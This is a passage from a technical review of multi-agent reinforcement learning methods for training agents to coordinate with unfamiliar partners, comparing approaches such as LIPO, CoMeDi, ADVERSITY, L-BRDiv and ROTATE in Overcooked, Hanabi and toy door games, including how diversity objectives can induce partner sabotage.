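These scores reflect the prediction network as well as the noisy partner. When Yan and colleagues tested the two parts separately, each improved on self-play in most kitchens, and the combination had the highest average. They also tested the noise alone in a simulated football game with three attackers. Agents trained by self-play scored in 79% of attempts with their training teammates but only 7% with agents from other runs. With added noise, the figures were 76% and 49%, though these came from only three training runs.

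The noisy copy still has the learner's own convention, however. In the two-door game, if the learner goes left with probability p, its partner goes left with probability q = ε/2 + (1 − ε)p. The pressure on the learner is 2q − 1, which equals (1 − ε)(2p − 1). Noise weakens this pressure but never reverses it, so the learner still ends up always choosing the door it first leaned towards. It sees its partner take the other door now and then, but never meets a partner that keeps going there. E3T adds some variety by giving the copy random predictions of what the learner will do, but these too change from step to step.

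### Different movements, same strategy

The main objection to these measures, which also applies to expected action variation, is that they count every difference in behaviour, whether or not it matters to the task. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) makes this objection with an Overcooked example in which cooks take different routes to do the same job. It proposes training partners to be incompatible with one another instead.

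Lupu and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. Their measure compares trajectories, the full sequences of situations and actions in an episode. Suppose two partners make identical choices in nine steps out of ten and always differ in the tenth. Their trajectories never match, so the divergence over whole trajectories is 1 bit, the maximum for two partners. Lupu and colleagues added a setting, γ, that controls how much of the episode the measure considers at once. At γ = 0 it compares one step at a time and averages the results, giving 0.1 for the same two partners. This stops a single trivial difference from earning the full bonus, but because neither setting takes account of the score, it also shrinks the reward for a single important difference, such as which cook gives way in a corridor.

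Experiments partly support the objection. McKee and colleagues had already found a game, HarvestPatch, where partners behaved very differently but the learner gained nothing in cross-play. Yan and colleagues varied ε in the Coordination Ring kitchen and found that scores rose and then fell as ε increased, peaking at 0.3 with AI partners and 0.5 with a human proxy. They concluded that making a partner's actions more varied is not enough alone. But learners did better with the entropy bonus than without it, so some of the extra variety was useful. The bonuses seem to be a useful but inefficient way of finding new conventions.

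More recent work tends to check the behaviour itself. Zhang and colleagues calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence for their partner populations, including for the most similar pair, since an average can hide two near-identical partners. They then examined what each partner did in particular situations to confirm that the conventions differed.

### When weak partners help

A weak partner leaves work undone, so the learner has to master more of the task. It also gets in the way, so the learner practices moving around it. This works only if the learner can score despite the partner. In Cramped Room, one cook can make soup alone, so the learner can score even with an untrained partner. In Forced Coordination, where the cooks depend on each other, a partner that acts at random rarely passes an onion, so the learner gets almost no reward to learn from. Yan and colleagues found that noise lowered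 scores in this kitchen and set ε to zero for it.

A learner trained with a weak partner can also leave the work to that partner. In *Curriculum Learning for Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bhati, Gottipati and colleagues (2023) saved copies of one Overcooked agent after 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 episodes, called them low-, medium- and high-skilled, and trained a new learner with each. Teams with the low-skilled partner scored highest, but the learner delivered almost nothing. With the medium-skilled partner, the team still scored well and the learner delivered the most soup.

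They also tried changing the partner after each third of training. Ordering the partners from high skill to low gave a higher final team score than ordering them from low to high. The result surprised the researchers, since competitive agents usually train against increasingly strong opponents.

The experiment provides little evidence about cooperation with strangers, because Bhati and colleagues measured scores only during training, with whichever partner the learner had at the time. The decreasing order took the lead in the final third, just when it switched to the partner that produced the highest team scores anyway. The skill labels are doubtful too, because they reflect only training time. The supposedly low-skilled agent delivered far more soup than the medium-skilled one, perhaps because it had not yet learned to share the work.

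### Which partners to practise with most

With the equal draws of Fictitious Co-Play, a learner can neglect hard partners and still raise its average. Zhao and colleagues instead rank the n partners from 1 for the easiest to n for the hardest, judged by the learner's current score with each, and draw partner i with probability

p_i = rank_i^β / Σ_j rank_j^β.

Suppose the learner scores 200, 100 and 50 with three partners. With β = 1, it trains with them one-sixth, one-third and one-half of the time. With β = 0, all three are equally likely. In the paper's tests, learners did worse without the weighting toward low-scoring partners.

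The minimax approach of Villin and colleagues takes the idea to its limit. It looks for the learner that does best under the least favourable mix of partners:

max over a, min over w, of Σ_i w_i · V(a, b_i),

where the weights w_i add up to 1. The algorithm repeatedly shifts weight towards the partners with which the learner scores worst and then improves the learner on the new mix. Consider a population of nine left-door partners and one right-door partner. In the single-round game, a learner trained on equal draws always goes left, scoring 0.9 on average but 0 with the odd one out. The minimax learner tosses a coin and scores 0.5 with everyone. Over ten rounds the sacrifice is much smaller, because the learner can watch and copy. Guessing left first gives an average of 9.9 and a worst score of 9, while tossing a coin first gives 9.5 with every partner.

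Villin and colleagues trained learners in two Overcooked kitchens with the same ten partners, changing only the weight given to each partner. They then tested the learners with new partners of their own and with the partners in Melting Pot, a public set of test scenarios.

| How the learner trained | Own new partners: average / worst | Melting Pot: average / worst |
|---|---|---|
| Least favourable mix, by score | 195.7 / 66.0 | 273.8 / 224.9 |
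| Least favourable mix, by regret | 172.2 / 65.1 | 206.8 / 148.7 |
| Equal draws | 151.4 / 33.6 | 171.8 / 106.3 |
| Self-play | 117.4 / 6.7 | 101.2 / 29.0 |

Regret is the gap between the best possible return with a partner and the return the learner actually gets.

The minimax learner also had a higher average score with the training partners, 266.9 against 209.7 for the learner trained with equal draws. Training with equal draws optimizes that average directly, so the second learner should have scored higher if fully trained. It had evidently not finished learning after 40 million steps. Villin and colleagues suggest that shifting the weights acts as a curriculum and speeds up learning. Some of the minimax learner's advantage might therefore disappear with longer training. The results also come from only three runs per method.

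Concentrating on the worst case can also backfire. Villin and colleagues tested this approach on three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The worst partner always betrays, so the learner trained almost entirely with it and never learned how to play with a cooperative partner. Its largest regret was 9.00, compared with 4.97 when partners were drawn equally often and 3.79 for the version that used regret.

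A partner that nobody can score with would be even worse, because it would get all the weight and the agent would learn nothing from it. Villin and colleagues assume that the population contains no such partner. Using regret avoids the problem, because even the best response to that partner scores zero, so the regret is zero. But calculating regret requires a best response to every partner. Villin and colleagues suspect that their estimates were too rough, which may explain why the regret version did worse in Overcooked.

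### How the older methods compare now

E3T remains a strong baseline. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), E3T came second to the paper's new method, TALENTS, and beat the other baselines, including a plain best response to a population. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) uses E3T and Maximum Entropy Population training for comparison.

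Researchers also still use Fictitious Co-Play, sometimes with fewer seeds than the original. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) trains it with eight. Strouse and colleagues got 9.1 deliveries with eight seeds and 10.6 with 32, so a new method that beats the eight-seed version may not beat the 32-seed version.

Newer methods use Trajectory Diversity as a component. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) runs it several times, each time with different extra rewards for intermediate steps, and has the resulting learners vote on every action.

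## Partners trained to be incompatible with one another

A designer can test whether a difference between two partners matters to the task by pairing one partner with the teammate that suits the other and checking the score. If the score stays high, the difference doesn't matter. Several methods from 2022 and 2023 build this check into training by rewarding each partner for succeeding with its own teammate and for failing with the other partners' teammates.

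### Self-play return minus cross-play return

LIPO, introduced by Charakorn and colleagues in 2023, has the simplest objective. Each partner b learns to maximise

V(b, b) − α · max over other partners c of V(b, c),

where V(b, b) is the self-play return and α sets the weight of the cross-play return V(b, c). Only the most compatible of the other partners counts.

Suppose a population for the single-round two-door game already contains a partner that always goes left. A new partner that goes left with probability q scores q² + (1 − q)² with its own copy and q with the old partner, so its objective is q² + (1 − q)² − αq. The objective equals 1 for always going right, 1 − α for always going left, and 0.5 − 0.5α for tossing a coin. Always going right is therefore best for any positive α, and random behaviour receives no bonus.

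The subtraction also changes where training ends up. In ordinary self-play, a new partner settles on whichever door it chooses more often at the start. With the subtraction, the derivative of the objective with respect to q is 4q − 2 − α. When α = 0.5, this is negative at q = 0.6, so even a partner that starts out going left 60% of the time ends up at the right-hand door.

Once the population covers every convention, a large α makes the objective favour a partner that cannot do the task. If the population already has a left-door and a right-door partner, a third partner that copies either one scores 1 − α, and one that tosses a coin scores half of that. When α is above 1, both scores are negative, so the coin-tosser's is higher.

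*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong et al., 2022) presents BRDiv, which trains each partner alongside a separate best response. With K partners b_1, …, b_K and best responses a_1, …, a_K, BRDiv fills a table with the returns C_ij = V(b_i, a_j). The objective is the sum of the diagonal entries C_ii plus the gaps C_ii − C_ij and C_ii − C_ji for every i ≠ j. In the two-door game, a left-door and a right-door partner score 2 from the diagonal and 4 from the gaps, for a total of 6. Two left-door partners score 2, and two coin-tossers score 1.

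In one of the test games, both players had to reach the same corner of a grid. A method without the cross-play term produced several partners that took different routes to the same corner, and no partners that went to two of the other corners. BRDiv produced partners for all four corners. Learners trained with its partners did best with unfamiliar teammates in this game and in Level-Based Foraging.

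In a cooking game, however, learners trained with BRDiv did worse than other learners when paired with hand-written teammates that could do only part of the task. BRDiv's objective rewards training partners for being nearly optimal with their best responses, so the learner gets no practice with weak partners. Fictitious Co-Play provides that practice by including half-trained checkpoints as partners.

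### Handshakes and sabotage

A partner can also get a low cross-play return by sabotaging the game whenever it plays with an unfamiliar agent. For example, suppose the ten-round door game had a third action, an alarm that ends the game immediately. The old partner always goes left. The table shows the scores of four possible new partners with α = 0.5.

| New partner | Self-play | Cross-play | Objective |
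|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Always right | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Right once, then always left | 10 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Right once, then left, but raises the alarm if the other agent did not open with right | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The last partner uses its opening move as a handshake, a signal for distinguishing a copy of itself from a stranger. Two copies both open with right, recognise each other and score 10. When the new partner plays with the old one, which opens with left, the alarm ends the game in the second round. Adding the alarm raises the objective from 5.5 to 10, the same as for the right-door partner, even though the new partner still cooperates only at the left-hand door after its opening move.

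A three-round opening allows eight different handshakes, so eight partners can each have their own and still all go left from the fourth round on. Any two of them would earn at least 7 points together without the alarm but earn at most 2 with it, so the population looks highly diverse. A learner trained with them has to discover eight arbitrary openings and never meets a partner that keeps going right.

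*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* describes a handshake in Overcooked. One cook puts a plate in a strange place, and if the other doesn't pick it up, the first cook sabotages the game. The handshake barely lowers the self-play score, because a good policy leaves many details open. Handshakes are impossible only in games where agents cannot see the effects of each other's moves, such as the single-round door game.

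The same paper explains what the objective leaves out. Suppose the aim is for every person the system meets to have at least one well-matched partner in the population. Adding partner b improves the average match by at least

p(b) · [V(b, b) − max over existing partners c of V(b, c)],

where p(b) is the probability that somebody plays like b. The cross-play objective keeps the bracket and drops p(b). A partner that sabotages after a failed handshake has a large value in the bracket, but hardly anyone plays that way, so adding it achieves almost nothing.

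In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in the card game. They used a simplified version of LIPO to train new agents to be incompatible with an existing one. A quarter of the training games were cross-play with the rewards reversed, and the rest were self-play. The new agents scored almost 24 out of 25 with copies of themselves and about 0 with the existing agent.

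A Hanabi team scores 0 if it loses all three lives by playing cards that don't fit on the stacks. On average, the new agents were responsible for 2.67 of the three lost lives. They also scored close to 0 with nearly every other agent, including agents they had not trained against. This suggests that they sabotaged any game in which they did not recognise their partner as a copy of themselves.

### Hiding the partner's identity in Hanabi

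To remove the benefit of recognising a stranger, Cui and colleagues developed a method called ADVERSITY. It relies on the fact that Hanabi players cannot see their own cards, so the same sequence of moves is compatible with many different hands. At each turn in training:

1. The new agent chooses a move in a real game.
2. The training program picks an imaginary partner. At first this is the existing agent with probability 0.25 and a copy of the new agent otherwise.
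3. The program draws a hand that the new agent could be holding. If it picked the existing agent, it assumes that the existing agent made all the earlier moves. Otherwise it assumes that an earlier version of the new agent made them.
4. With this hand, it plays out the chosen move and the imaginary partner's reply. Points count against the new agent if the partner is the existing agent, and in its favour otherwise.
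5. The program returns to the real game, makes the chosen move there and continues to the next turn.

The new agent cannot tell from the game so far whether its next points will count for or against it. Its partner is more likely to be a copy of itself than the existing agent, so deliberately playing a useless card is usually a mistake. The agent does better with moves that its copy interprets correctly and the existing agent misreads.

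Training repeats this over seven levels, with each level interpreting its own past moves through the policy of the level below. The lowest level assumes that earlier moves were random, so a hint has only its literal meaning and arbitrary codes cannot develop. The probability of picking the existing agent falls to zero by the fifth level, but the incompatible conventions persist because each level still relies on the level below to interpret moves.

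The table compares the two methods for four existing agents. Rank Bot prefers number hints, Color Bot prefers colour hints, Clone Bot imitates human play, and OBL was trained to avoid arbitrary conventions. Each cell gives the simplified LIPO result first and the ADVERSITY result second.

| Existing agent | Score with the existing agent | Score between separate training runs | Knowingly unplayable cards per game |
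|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 0.00 / 1.94 | 0.64 / 24.09 | 2.36 / 0.06 |
| Color Bot | 0.01 / 2.98 | 1.36 / 10.93 | 1.14 / 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | 0.00 / 7.48 | 6.22 / 21.38 | 2.17 / 0.05 |
| OBL | 0.00 / 9.07 | 3.39 / 8.33 | 2.04 / 0.09 |

ADVERSITY's agents were less incompatible with the existing agents, but almost never sabotaged them. They knowingly played unplayable cards about as often as OBL does with a copy of itself, which is 0.057 times per game and results from mistakes and risky bets.

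The agents trained against Rank Bot are the best evidence of a real new convention. They used colour hints to mark playable cards, and one scored 2.2 with Rank Bot but 19.8 with Color Bot, which it had never trained with. The agent trained against Rank Bot using simplified LIPO instead scored 1.1 with Color Bot.

The method works only in turn-based games where everyone sees each move and some information stays hidden. In a standard Overcooked kitchen, both cooks see everything, so there is no hidden information to redraw.

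### Mixed play

CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, deals with sabotage in games where nothing is hidden. It trains partners one at a time and keeps the earlier ones frozen. Each new partner b maximises

V(b, b) − α · V(b, c) + β · M(b, c),

where c is the earlier partner most compatible with b. The last term is the return from mixed play, which works as follows:

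1. Pick a random moment in the episode.
2. Until that moment, choose each player's action at every step from either b's policy or c's, at random. Ignore any points.
3. From then on, let two copies of b play to the end, and count their points.

Mixed play therefore starts self-play from situations that look like cross-play. After a failed handshake, b may play the rest of the episode with a copy of itself, in which case sabotage would lower its score.

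In the ten-round door game, suppose for simplicity that the switch always comes after the first round. The sabotaging partner opens with right and the old partner with left. Random mixing produces two right-hand openings only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one copy sees the wrong opening and raises the alarm, so M is 9/4, or 2.25. For each of the three honest partners, M is 9. With α = 0.5, the objectives are:

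| New partner | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 5 | 7.25 | 14 |
| Always right | 10 | 12.25 | 19 |
| Right once, then left | 5.5 | 7.75 | 14.5 |
| Right once, then left, with the alarm | 10 | 10.56 | 12.25 |

With β = 1, sabotage ranks last. With β = 0.25, it ranks below the right-door partner but above both partners that reuse the left-hand door. A small weight on mixed play is enough to keep sabotage from ranking first while there are new conventions to find, but it may not be once they run out.

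The CoMeDi paper tested different weights in a game called Balance Beam, in which two players stand on a line of five spaces. Both must move on each of two turns, and they score by landing on the same space. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty. The researchers trained one partner, then trained a second to be incompatible with the first.

| Weight β | Self-play (maximum 2) | Cross-play with the first partner | Cross-play games in which a player stepped off |
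|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% |

Without mixed play, the second partner had the lowest cross-play return, partly because players stepped off the line. With a mixed-play weight of 0.5, self-play was perfect and players never stepped off the line. With a weight of 1, the second partner achieved a perfect score with the first in 24% of games, so too much mixed play made it less distinct from the first.

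They then trained learners for Overcooked's Coordination Ring with populations of eight partners and tested them with 25 people in 40-second games. The CoMeDi learner scored 3.68 on average, against 2.48 for a learner whose partners were trained without mixed play, 2.24 for one trained with a bonus for different actions, and 2.08 for a self-play agent. An expert human partner averaged 3.25, and CoMeDi's lead over the expert was only just significant (p = 0.045).

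The eight partners covered human play unevenly. Of 5,000 situations in the games with people, 2,349 clearly matched one of their conventions. Half of those matched the first partner, which came from ordinary self-play, and three of the eight conventions never came up. Still, no participant stuck to a single convention, so knowing several was probably useful.

### Why the incentive to sabotage remains

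Mixed play discourages sabotage, but the objective still rewards a low cross-play return however the partner achieves it. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) reports that some CoMeDi partners continue to sabotage. In its test, two players had to meet at one of four landmarks, and the episode ended early if either left the area. The researchers trained eight partners in sequence and counted how often each partner's cross-play episodes ended this way.

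With LIPO, 59% of cross-play games ended early on average. CoMeDi reduced this to 9%, all from the last two partners. The seventh ended 17.5% of its games early and the eighth 57%. There were only four landmarks for eight partners, so these two may have sabotaged games because no unused landmark was left, as we would expect from the door game.

The test probably makes CoMeDi look worse than it should. It used a mixed-play weight of 0.25 and a cross-play weight of 0.5, while CoMeDi's designers recommend starting with about 1 and 0.5. With a mixed-play weight of 0.25, sabotage also beats copying an old convention in the door game. The result therefore shows that mixed play needs a large enough weight, but not whether the recommended weight would have prevented the sabotage.

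Later methods change the incentive itself, by guaranteeing that partners remain competent or by drawing them from a frozen model of recorded play.

### Minimum coverage sets

Even without sabotage, making partners as incompatible as possible can miss conventions the learner needs. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) starts from what the learner has to know. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any of its policies would leave some partner without a best response.

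In the single-round door game, the best response is to go left with a partner that goes left more than half the time, and right with one that goes left less than half the time. If the partner goes left exactly half the time, both choices are equally good. The minimum coverage set therefore has two policies, always left and always right, even though there are infinitely many possible partners. A designer needs only one training partner for each policy in the set.

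Their example of a missed convention is a grid with four corners. The two players' reward depends on where each one ends up:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The best response to a partner heading for a corner is to go to the same corner, so the minimum coverage set has four policies. Four partners that each choose a different corner have a total self-play return of 36 and a total cross-play return of 48. If two go to A and two go to B, the self-play total rises to 40 and the cross-play total falls to 40. An objective that subtracts α times the total cross-play return gives 36 − 48α for the first population and 40 − 40α for the second. The second always scores higher, so no choice of α leads to partners for C and D. BRDiv's objective has the same problem, since it gives 36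 + 120α for the first population and 40 + 160α for the second.

This result partly depends on the form of LIPO's objective. If each partner is penalised only for its most compatible counterpart, as in the earlier formula, the total is 36 − 24α for the four corners and 40 − 40α for the alternative. The four corners then have the higher total whenever α is above 0.25.

L-BRDiv, the method that Rahman and colleagues propose, replaces the fixed weight with constraints. It maximises the total return of each partner b_i with its intended teammate a_i, on condition that for every other pair j,

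V(b_i, a_j) + τ ≤ V(b_i, a_i) and V(b_j, a_i) + τ ≤ V(b_i, a_i).

Each partner must do better with its own teammate than with any other partner's teammate, by a small margin τ, and each teammate must do better with its own partner than with any other. The four corners satisfy this condition with τ = 0.5, because 6 + 0.5 is less than 8. Two partners that both go to A fail this condition, because 10 + 0.5 is more than 10.

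During training, each constraint has its own weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the partners violate the constraint and falls to zero once they satisfy it. A partner then gains nothing by lowering its cross-play return further. The designer also doesn't have to search for a single α, which for LIPO had to be set anywhere from 0.08 to 8 depending on the game.

L-BRDiv was the only method tested that found all four corners. In a game with three objects to collect, it found five of the six possible collection orders in three runs and four in the other run, more than LIPO or BRDiv. L-BRDiv's learners did significantly better with unfamiliar teammates in three of the four games. In the fourth, two agents who went to different corners always scored zero, so the scoring gave LIPO and BRDiv no incentive to miss a corner, and BRDiv did slightly better than L-BRDiv. The test teammates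 were hand-written and mostly followed the same corners and collection orders that a good population should cover, so these results are less informative about human teammates.

L-BRDiv does not prevent sabotage. A partner that demands a handshake (a secret opening signal) needs its own best response, so each new handshake adds a policy to the minimum coverage set. Rahman and colleagues kept handshakes from forming in their experiments by hiding the teammate's actions, but they argue against excluding saboteurs in general, since a future teammate might behave that way. Cui and colleagues do not consider adapting to such partners a goal. The two groups disagree about which teammates the learner will meet. Preparing for handshakes makes sense if another training program produced the teammate, but much less sense if the teammate is a person.

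### The cost, and learned world models

All these methods require partners to play with one another during training, so each new partner takes more computation than the last. With m current partners and b episodes per batch, LIPO needs b · m episodes for each training update and CoMeDi needs b · (m + 1). Doubling the population therefore roughly quadruples the total number of episodes. ADVERSITY also has to train seven levels of policy for every new agent, along with models for guessing the hidden cards, and Cui and colleagues say its main limitation is the amount of computation it needs.

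*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* reduces the amount of real play needed. Its method, XPM-WM, first trains one partner and a world model, a neural network that predicts how the game will respond to the players' actions. Later partners learn mostly from games simulated inside this model. The simulation can start from any recorded situation, so the program can run self-play from situations reached in cross-play. This replaces mixed play without requiring extra episodes in the real game. In the landmark test, a version with a perfect model of the game cut early endings to about 1%.

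In the five standard Overcooked kitchens, the first stage took 20 to 80 million steps, and each later partner took 2 to 4 million. With the paper's settings, eight partners would need roughly 34 to 108 million steps of real play, depending on the kitchen, compared with about 216 million for LIPO and 258 million for CoMeDi. For a population of two, the older methods need fewer steps. These figures exclude simulated steps, which also take computing time.

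| Method | Dishes in self-play | Dishes in cross-play | Dishes by a learner with held-out partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIPO | 8.95 | 1.32 | 5.66 |
| CoMeDi | 9.35 | 2.80 | 5.11 |
| XPM-WM | 12.36 | 0.42 | 5.80 |

XPM-WM's partners were the most capable and the least compatible with one another, but this hardly improved the learner. In a study with 40 people, learners trained with the three populations scored similarly. The main benefit of XPM-WM is therefore that it needs less real play.

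The 2025 study also casts doubt on how much sabotage harms the final learner, since the one trained with LIPO's partners did about as well as the others. In the earlier CoMeDi study with 25 people, removing mixed play had cut the score by a third. The results may differ partly because CoMeDi's learner imitated its partners' self-play games, while the 2025 learners practised by playing with the partners.

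The researchers also used world models to generate partners by two of the older methods. With Fictitious Co-Play, the learner delivered 6.18 dishes, up from 5.97 with the original version. With Maximum Entropy Population training, it delivered only 3.38, down from 6.25. The researchers suspect that errors build up in the second method because its entropy bonus depends on predicting how every earlier partner would behave in each simulated situation.

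## Requiring that a difficult partner be able to succeed

Partners trained to be incompatible earn reward when unfamiliar agents fail with them, whatever the cause of the failure. Two methods from 2025 also search for partners that the learner does badly with, but only accept those that could have succeeded with another agent. The methods define success differently, and each accepts some partners that the other rejects.

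### How regret keeps generated mazes solvable

The idea comes from level generation. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), one learning agent designs mazes for another. If the designer is rewarded whenever the other agent fails, it learns to wall off the goal, and the other agent has nothing to learn from. Random mazes have a different fault, because scattered blocks rarely form corridors.

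Their method, PAIRED, uses three agents. The adversary designs a maze, and two agents then play it. The protagonist is the one the researchers want to train, and the antagonist is on the adversary's side. The regret of the maze is

regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist),

where U is an agent's return in that maze. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise the regret, while the protagonist learns to lower it. Nobody knows the best possible return in a brand-new maze, so the antagonist stands in for a perfect player.

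Suppose a maze pays more the sooner an agent reaches the goal. Four mazes might then give these returns:

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No path to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short path that both agents find | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short path that only the antagonist finds | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Long path that only the antagonist finds | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The adversary gains nothing from an impossible maze and most from the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist solves it, the adversary has to find a slightly harder one. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021), a blog post about the method, describes the result as a curriculum that nobody had to design.

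The researchers also proved that if training settles at a point where neither side can gain by changing, the protagonist's policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret. Training several agents at once doesn't always settle, so the proof doesn't guarantee that any particular run will reach such a policy.

In a hand-designed maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against an adversary trained only to make them fail and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In a harder hand-designed maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%.

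### How a partner can get round the protection

Unlike a maze, whose walls are the same for everyone, a partner can cooperate with one teammate and sabotage another. Suppose the learner always goes left in the ten-round door game with an alarm that ends play.

| Partner | Return with its best response | Return with the learner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the alarm at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 10 | 10 | 0 |
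| Always right | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Right once, then left, but raises the alarm if the other agent did not open with right | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A generator rewarded for regret gains nothing by producing the first partner, which is the equivalent of an impossible maze. But the last partner, which sabotages only strangers, yields as much regret as the honest right-door partner.

Maximising regret can also select partners that achieve very little with anyone. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman et al., 2025) illustrates this with a one-round game. If the partner plays X, the team earns 5 whatever the learner does. If it plays Y, the team earns 1 when the learner plays A and 0 when it plays B. A learner that plays A with probability p has a regret of 0 with X and 1 − p with Y. The partner that maximises regret therefore plays Y, although the team can then earn at most 1 point out of a possible 5.

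### ROTATE: a bonus for competence

ROTATE makes partners and trains the learner in alternation:

1. Freeze the learner.
2. Train a new partner from scratch, along with its own best response, to give the learner high regret while remaining competent.
3. Add the partner to a store of all earlier partners.
4. Train the learner with partners from the store, each equally likely, then go back to the first step.

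The program repeats this 20 or 30 times, depending on the task. Each new partner targets a weakness that the learner still has.

Let V(b, a | s) be the return that partner b and learner a earn from situation s onwards, and BR(b) the best response to b. Wang and colleagues define cooperative regret as

CR(a, b, s) = V(b, BR(b) | s) − V(b, a | s).

The first term doesn't depend on the learner, so for a fixed set of partners, lowering the learner's average regret is the same as raising its average return. Nobody knows in advance which partners the learner will meet, so ROTATE is designed to lower the learner's highest regret across all competent partners. A partner qualifies if its competence, measured from the start of the game, reaches a threshold K.

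To keep partners above the threshold, the researchers first consider adding a bonus with weight λ. With s₀ as the start of the game, the partner maximises

CR(a, b, s₀) + λ · V(b, BR(b) | s₀).

In the X and Y game, playing X now scores 5λ and playing Y scores 1 − p + λ, so X scores higher whenever λ is above 0.25.

Their first theorem gives the competence that a given weight guarantees. Let C be the partner's competence, R_max the highest competence any partner can have, and R_min the lowest return any partner can inflict on the learner. A partner that maximises the objective satisfies

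C ≥ (λ · R_max + R_min) / (λ + 1).

Regret is never negative, so the most competent partner scores at least λ · R_max on the objective. The partner that maximises the objective must score at least as much. Its score is (1 + λ) · C minus the learner's return, and that return is at least R_min, so its score is at most (1 + λ) · C − R_min. Combining these lower and upper limits on the score proves the bound.

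Suppose the best possible return is 1, the worst is 0 and the designer wants a competence of 0.8. The weight must then be at least (0.8 − 0) / (1 − 0.8) = 4. A weight of 1 guarantees only 0.5 and a weight of 9 guarantees 0.9, while no finite weight guarantees 1.

### Why competence at the start is not enough

Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a narrow kitchen. It cooks well, but if a teammate comes too close, it stops for safety and blocks the corridor for the rest of the episode. The best-response teammate keeps its distance, so the robot is fully competent when competence is measured from the start of the episode. But once the robot has stopped, no teammate can finish a dish.

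The alarm partner also earns 10 with its best response. Its bonus is therefore 10λ, the same as the honest right-door partner's, so raising λ doesn't favor either one.

The researchers therefore define sabotage by the incentive behind it. An objective encourages sabotage if a partner can raise its score by becoming incompetent in situations it reaches with the learner. The robot chef's stopping counts as sabotage if it learned to stop because that raised the learner's regret, but not if it learned to stop because its designers valued safety. A low return for the learner is acceptable, even desirable, as long as a better teammate could still do well from the same situation.

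ROTATE's actual objective measures regret and competence in the middle of the game as well as at the start:

E_XP[CR] + E_SP[CR] + λ₁ · E_XP[V(b, BR(b) | s)] + λ₂ · E_SP[V(b, BR(b) | s)].

E_XP averages over situations s that the partner reaches with the learner (cross-play), and E_SP averages over those it reaches with its best response (self-play). To measure all four terms, the program interrupts games and swaps the partner's teammate. Unlike CoMeDi's mixed play, which starts from random mixtures of policies, ROTATE uses situations that the learner itself reaches.

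Suppose that in the first round of the door game, the partner goes right and the learner goes left. The program then replaces the learner with the best response. With the honest right-door partner, the best response earns the remaining 9 points, so the regret from this situation is 9 and the competence bonus is 9λ₁. With the alarm partner, the best response earns nothing, so the partner loses both the regret and the bonus.

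Swapping in the other direction makes the handshake less useful. After both agents have opened with right, the program replaces the best response with the left-going learner. Because the opening was the one it checks for, the alarm partner goes left too, so the learner earns all 9 remaining points and the regret is 0. With the honest right-door partner, the regret would still be 9.

A second theorem extends the guarantee to these situations. If the relevant best and worst averages are again 1 and 0, the partner's average competence is at least Λ / (Λ + 2), where Λ = λ₁ + λ₂, so setting both weights to 4 guarantees at least 0.8. Because the guarantee covers only the average, a partner could still be useless in a situation that rarely arises.

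### Testing for sabotage

Wang and colleagues built a five-round game to test whether the new objective works. Each agent chooses H, T or S in every round. H and T are two ways to cooperate, while S loses the team a point and ends the game. If nobody plays S, each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 situations in which the game is still going.

The comparison used the last partner generated in each of three runs. Partners trained only on regret from the start of the game chose S with a probability near 1 in over a third of the 341 situations. ROTATE's partners almost never chose S in any situation.

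The researchers also varied the weights. When the competence bonus applied only at the start, the average sabotage probability was still 0.21 with a weight of 5. With the full objective, it was zero at λ₁ = 3 and λ₂ = 0, and 0.08 at λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 5. λ₁ probably works better because it rewards competence in the situations where sabotage would otherwise be advantageous.

### Six benchmark tasks

The main tests used Level-Based Foraging and the five standard Overcooked kitchens, with 9 to 13 held-out partners per task. Some of these partners came from self-play, some from BRDiv, and the rest from hand-written programs. The table gives average scores, measured as the percentage of food collected in foraging and points for delivered soup in the kitchens. "Minimax" is a version of the same loop in which partners only minimise the learner's return.

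| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | Fictitious Co-Play | PAIRED | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 77.9 | 63.8 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 129.0 | 85.8 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 181.6 | 186.2 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 75.3 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 78.3 | 101.6 | 77.9 |
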